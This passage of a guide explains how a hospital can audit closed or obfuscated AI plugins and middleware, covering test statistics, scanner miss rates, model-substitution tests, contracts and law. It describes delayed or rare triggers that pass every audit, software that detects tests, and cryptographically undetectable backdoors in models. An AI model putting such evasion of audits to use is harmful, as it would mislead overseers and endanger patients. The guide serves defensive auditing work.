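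An engineer should test that whatever the hospital installs refuses bad messages. In an isolated copy of the system, the engineer changes the dose in a signed call, deletes the signature, replays an old call, and alters the request. The server should refuse all four and record the reason each time. A checking program that accepts unsigned calls is worse than none, because everyone will assume that the messages are safe.

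## Auditing integrations whose code is closed or obfuscated

A signature shows that a message arrived as its sender wrote it, but a supplier can validly sign a harmful message. Somebody has to examine a supplier's software to find out what it does, but many suppliers sell only a compiled program or an online service. Others obfuscate their code to make it hard to read.

Suppose the hospital wants to add a closed plugin that checks drug interactions. The plugin receives a drug list and returns a verdict on each pair, such as "serious" for warfarin and ibuprofen. If it wrongly returned "no interaction", the model might pass that on to the patient. The pharmacy system's rules wouldn't catch the error, because no refill is involved.

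### Five levels of access

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | How the system answered the test questions | Hidden triggers; copying of data; which component caused a result |
| Logs | What happened to real requests at the recorded points | Anything between those points; entries that the log's owner changed |
| Source code | What the code can do, including triggers that a reader recognises | Whether this code is the code that runs |
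| Source tied to the running program | That the reviewed code handles the messages | Settings the program fetches later; faults the reviewers missed |
| Inspection on site | Who can change the system, and whether other versions exist | Changes after the visit; very careful concealment |

An auditor who can only query a product can't study its parts separately. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives input and output filters as an example. If a drug interaction checker answers 300 questions correctly, the auditor still doesn't know whether it consults a maintained drug database or forwards the questions to a language model.

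Logs cover real patients, which is a big advantage over invented ones, though a supplier's log is weaker evidence than the hospital's own.

Source code is the first level at which an auditor can find a trigger without setting it off by chance. Obfuscation removes much of that benefit. Some obfuscation is routine, as when web developers compress JavaScript so that pages load faster, and the supplier can then provide the readable original. Code that decrypts itself or downloads more code while running is a reason to stop the review, because the auditor hasn't seen what will run.

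To confirm that a local plugin was built from the reviewed source, an engineer builds that source and checks that the result has the same hash as the delivered file. For an online service, the supplier would need to run the code in an enclave that the hospital can verify. Even then, the audit may no longer apply to the live system if the settings change. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for examining the leading AI companies, describes this as "configuration drift", in which a supplier keeps the same model but swaps a filter or changes the routing for some users or times of day. The hospital should therefore ask for the settings as well as the code.

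Auditors also have good reason to query the system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that querying is the minimum for an informative audit because it provides concrete evidence about the actual system. That is a fair point against audits that consist of reading documents. But the paper also says that the results of audits based on querying are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. This claim is too strong, because software that detects a test can behave differently during it.

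### What 300 clean tests rule out

Suppose the interaction checker gives a wrong verdict on a fraction p of requests, chosen at random. The probability that n tests all come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1% and n is 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 clean tests rule out, at 95% confidence, only error rates above about 1%. At a 1% error rate, 100,000 patients' requests would produce about 1,000 wrong verdicts.

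| Clean tests | Highest rate still plausible | Wrong verdicts in 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | About 3,000 |
| 300 | 1% | About 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 10 |

Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives a quick approximation. This assumes that the grader recognises every wrong verdict. If it catches only half of them, 300 clean tests rule out only rates above about 2%.

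Judging an integration by its clean test results assumes that the tests resemble real use. A trigger, which makes the code misbehave only on requests that meet some condition, breaks that assumption. Let q be the share of test requests that meet the condition, and r the share of real requests that do. The probability that n independent tests all come back clean is (1 − q)ⁿ, which doesn't depend on r. If q is zero, every test will pass, however many are run, even if r is large.

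The router that Liu and colleagues found, which waited for 50 requests before altering any, would always pass a 10-request probe. An auditor who applied the formula to those ten clean results would conclude that the router alters at most about 26% of requests. If it altered every request after the first 50, it would alter 99.95% of the first 100,000.

As a partial remedy, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) recommends using prompts that look like ordinary traffic, so that a provider can't detect the tests and treat them differently. This helps against software that tries to detect auditors, but not against a trigger that responds only to one rare drug or a particular future date.

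The hospital can do better by checking real requests after the plugin has answered them. Each day, a program picks a random sample from the hospital's own log, and a pharmacist compares the verdicts with a trusted reference. The plugin can't treat the sampled requests differently, because the program picks them only after the plugin has answered. The share of triggered requests in the sample therefore matches the share in real use, apart from chance, and the formula works again for that period. But patients have already read the answers by the time the pharmacist checks them. The hospital doesn't need a sample where a program can check every request, for example by comparing a dose with the prescription.

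### What scanners miss in malicious tools

If the supplier does provide source code, a scanner looks like an easy way to examine it. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested six scanners and a combined one that flagged a tool if any of the six did.

They had language models write 1,300 small malicious tools, then hid code of this kind in 5,727 real tools from public marketplaces. Each tool did one of 13 harmful things, such as stealing credentials or deleting files. For comparison, the researchers ran the scanners on 1,147 repositories of real tools that they took to be harmless. Averaged over the 13 kinds of harm, three of the scanners performed as follows:

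| Scanner | Standalone malicious tools missed | Malicious code in real tools missed | Harmless repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal, a general malware service | 100% | 99.7% of a sample | 0% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 70% | 63% | 0.6% |
| All six combined | 26% | 8% | 66% |

The middle columns give the false negative rate, the share of malicious tools that a scanner missed. Readers can easily confuse this rate with the chance that a tool with a clean result is malicious, which also depends on how common malicious tools are.

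The combined scanner's 8% comes with many false alarms: the last column shows that it flags two-thirds of harmless repositories. Such a scanner will also flag many malicious tools for the wrong reason, because of the ordinary code around the malicious part. Hu and colleagues give this as one possible explanation for why the scanners sometimes did better on hidden code than on standalone tools. Two of them read 200 of the flagged harmless tools by hand and found nothing explicitly malicious.

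The combined scanner's overall accuracy was 81.4%. But 7,027 of the 8,174 samples were malicious, so a program that flagged every sample would have scored 86%.

Real marketplaces contain far fewer malicious tools. If 1 in 100 plugins were malicious (an invented figure), a flag from the combined scanner would raise the chance that a plugin is malicious to only about 1.4%, while a clean result would lower it to about 0.2%. A clean result would therefore be useful, but the scanner would flag most plugins, and an engineer would have to read those.

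Harmful code would probably be harder to detect against a determined attacker than it was in the study. The study's harmful code ran every time an agent called the tool instead of waiting for a trigger, so running the tool once in a sandbox could have exposed much of it. None of the 13 kinds of harm in the study involved returning a false medical result. A drug-interaction checker that falsely reports "no interaction" for one pair of drugs may contain nothing that a scanner would recognise as an attack. If a supplier offers its tool only as an online service, these scanners have no code to scan.

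### Testing for a substituted model

The interaction checker may itself use a language model, and its supplier may have promised a particular one. Researchers have developed statistical tests to check for a different model using only the returned text.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) test for model substitution by asking for numerical facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, where different models tend to give different answers. The test detected all 155 substitutions they tried, with no false alarms. When they tested six resellers, 7 of 27 combinations of reseller and model didn't match the reference service.

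As with a relay's low score, a mismatch isn't proof of substitution. An honest supplier may choose a different temperature (a setting for how random the model's wording is), discourage repeated words or add a system prompt. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses these false alarms directly. The auditor needs a copy of the promised model and proceeds in three steps:

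1. The copy scores each answer by how surprising its words are: z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation. An answer from the promised model should usually score near zero.
2. The auditor adjusts the temperature used in the scoring until the scores for the whole batch balance out. This removes most of the effect of honest settings, which shift all the answers together.
3. The auditor counts the answers that still score above 3. The test raises an alarm if there are more of them than honest settings normally produce.

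The researchers set that limit by running the promised model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and using the most lenient result. The choice of configurations matters because, without the ones that discourage repetition, the test would have wrongly flagged the model's own developer.

The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 ordinary services that the researchers considered honest. With 200 requests and a tenth of the answers replaced, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. But it never detected an older version of the same model, served by the developer's own platform with typical user settings. Even when that version supplied a quarter of the answers, the test detected it only 7% of the time. Wu and colleagues had similar trouble with a related model. This is a serious weakness because a cheaper related model is the most tempting substitute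 for a supplier.

If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a hospital that tests monthly has a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of at least one false alarm in a year. Repeating the test can help identify alarms caused by chance, but an unusual, legitimate setting would trigger the alarm again. The hospital should ask the supplier about its settings before accusing it of anything.

*API-TAIL* also works only for open-weight models, because the auditor has to run a copy of the model. For closed models, the hospital can compare the supplier's answers with those from the official service, as Fang and colleagues did. A supplier could probably evade either kind of test if it tried.

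### What theory says about hidden behaviour

No auditing program can correctly determine, for every program it reads, whether that program would ever alter a dose. If one could, it could also determine whether any program Q ever finishes. Someone would only need to write a new program that runs Q in isolation and then alters a dose, because the new program would alter a dose only if Q finished. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine whether Q finishes for every Q.

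This proof applies to a tool that must correctly classify every possible program, with no limit on the program's time or memory. A hospital can manage with a tool that sometimes returns "cannot tell", treat that result as a rejection, and ask the supplier for simpler code. A drug interaction checker that looks up pairs of drugs in a table can be short enough for an engineer to read in full.

Machine learning models are harder to inspect than ordinary code. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. They prove that a dishonest company can plant a backdoor that lets it change the decision on any application by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount. They give two kinds of proof:

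- Against an auditor who can only send queries, the method works for any model. Without the secret key, the auditor can't feasibly find even one application on which the original and altered models differ. The proof assumes that nobody can forge digital signatures.
- Against an auditor who has the complete model and its training data, the proof covers only two simple training methods. It assumes that certain mathematical problems, which researchers believe to be hard, really are.

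Both results concern classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. They don't show that every language model could contain an undetectable backdoor, and they don't directly apply to middleware code. But the first method has a close equivalent in middleware. A plugin could be written to misbehave only when a message contains a valid signature from the attacker, and no realistic number of queries would reveal this. An engineer with readable source code could notice the signature check and ask what it was for. Source code therefore helps more in auditing middleware than weights do in auditing a model.

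*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who plant a backdoor only through the labels on poisoned training examples. It shows that a defender can reconstruct the trigger's rule, given full access to the model and as many labelled examples of triggering and harmless inputs as the attacker used. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the theory. This doesn't contradict the earlier result by Goldwasser and colleagues, whose attacker tampers with the model by other means.

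The result is of limited use to the hospital because an auditor who suspects a trigger rarely has examples of it. Kaneko also leaves out backdoors that fetch instructions from an outside server, and treats them as a network control problem. The hospital already has that control for plugins if it lets them connect only to approved addresses.

### Why suppliers keep code secret, and the replies

A supplier can have legitimate reasons to keep its code and logs private. It may have spent years on the code and fear that a competitor will copy it, or that a leak would help attackers. The code may include other companies' work under licences that forbid disclosure, and the logs can contain other customers' data. A hospital that demands copies of all of it will probably be refused.

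Auditors have no better way to find a hidden trigger than direct access to the source code, as the case of the signature check shows. Yet some suppliers go so far as to argue that auditors don't need the code. According to Casper and colleagues, Google told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. That may often be true of average performance.

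The supplier can let auditors examine the code without releasing it. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites the "clean rooms" that companies use during mergers, where a separate team reads confidential material in an isolated environment. Auditors can also work at the supplier's offices or on monitored computers. In a trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, the non-profit OpenMined used enclaves to keep both the model and the test questions confidential. As of January 2026, it had done this only on small systems that weren't in production.

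An independent laboratory can examine the product once and report to many customers. The report should name the exact version, the settings and the laboratory's level of access, because a finding of no problems means little without them. The hospital should also find out who paid for the audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who earn most of their income from a few large clients. It roughly estimates that its lightest audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 for a leading AI company. Auditing a drug-interaction plugin should cost far less, but sharing the cost among several hospitals still makes sense.

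Escrow means that a neutral company holds the source code and releases it under agreed conditions, usually if the supplier goes bankrupt. Escrow alone gives the hospital no assurance today, because the deposited code may never have been examined. Escrow becomes useful for auditing if the contract lets an examiner read the code, build it and compare the result with the delivered product.

### What contracts and the law provide

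The hospital's best chance of getting access is to negotiate it into the contract before signing. The contract should let an independent auditor examine the code and settings. It should also explicitly let the hospital test the live service without warning, since a supplier's standard terms may forbid this. The supplier should have to keep logs for an agreed period, announce changes and cooperate after an incident. The hospital also needs a practical remedy, such as the right to suspend the service immediately without paying a penalty.

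If a supplier agrees by contract to use one model but quietly uses another, the contract helps only after someone discovers the switch.

The law gives deployers less access than they might expect, and some of it doesn't apply yet. The EU's AI Act places most duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems, which include many systems for deciding on public benefits or assessing creditworthiness. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that a 2026 amendment postponed the main deadline for these uses by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, and other deadlines to August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, which in the Act's 2024 text include medical devices. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the amendment changed little of substance and mainly delayed the deadlines.

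| Law | What suppliers must do | When | What the hospital doesn't automatically get |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024 text, with the 2026 dates) | Document high-risk systems, make them keep logs and give deployers instructions | December 2027 or August 2028 | Source code, which regulators can demand only as a last resort |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act (2024) | Fix vulnerabilities, list software components and report flaws that attackers are exploiting | Reporting since September 11, 2026; most other duties from December 11, 2027 | The list of components; any cover for medical devices or for most standalone online services |
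| US law on connected medical devices (section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act) | Give the Food and Drug Administration a plan for handling vulnerabilities and a software bill of materials | Since 2023 | The documents, which go to the regulator |

The EU AI Act may help a hospital that builds its own assistant get information from plugin vendors. A deployer takes on a provider's heavy duties if it puts its own name on a system, substantially modifies it or turns it to a high-risk use, as Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. But the 2024 text also requires suppliers of components for a high-risk system to agree in writing with its provider on the information and technical access they will supply. Suppliers of most free and open-source components are exempt. A hospital that counts as the provider of a high-risk system could cite this rule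 when a vendor refuses to answer questions, though the text still protects trade secrets.

The patient assistant may count as a medical device, depending on its intended purpose and the country. US law exempts some software that supports health professionals, but that exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients directly. The hospital's lawyers should settle this early, because it determines which of these laws apply. They should work from the current official texts, since the EU changed its dates only this year.

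### When missing access should mean rejection

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors count it against a company when it refuses access without adequate justification. A hospital can reasonably do the same, but closed code is no safer when the vendor has a good reason for withholding it. The hospital should therefore decide whether to use a component based mainly on what that component could do.

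The hospital can assume that the component is hostile and detects every test. If controls the hospital runs itself would still keep the harm acceptably small, it can use the component without seeing the code. Otherwise, the supplier has to provide readable source code and show that the running program was built from it. If the supplier won't, the hospital gives the component a narrower role in which those controls are enough, or rejects it if no useful role remains.

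| Closed component | Worst it could do | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Plugin for clinic opening hours | Return wrong hours, or instructions to the model | Accept, if it receives no patient data and can return only days and times |
| Refill plugin | Submit a false draft | Accept for drafts, because the pharmacy system checks each one |
| Interaction checker | Declare a dangerous pair safe | Narrow: it may add a warning but never remove one |
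| Obfuscated wrapper library | Anything the application server can do | Reject, or run it in a separate process with no credentials or network access and compare its output with the approved prompt |

In its narrower role, the interaction checker runs alongside the pharmacist's fixed warnings and the hospital's existing interaction database. The portal shows a warning if any of them produces one, and it never reports a drug pair to the model as safe just because the checker returned no warning. A hostile checker could omit its own warnings or raise false ones, but it couldn't hide the warning about warfarin and ibuprofen. The hospital would still have to limit false warnings, since patients who see too many will stop reading them.

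Applied strictly, the rule would also exclude every closed language model from giving medical advice, because no outside control catches every false sentence. Switching to an open-weight model wouldn't fully solve this, since having the weights doesn't guarantee that anyone can find a backdoor in them. The hospital can instead use pharmacist-written text, like the fixed warning about ibuprofen, for every question where a wrong answer could kill.
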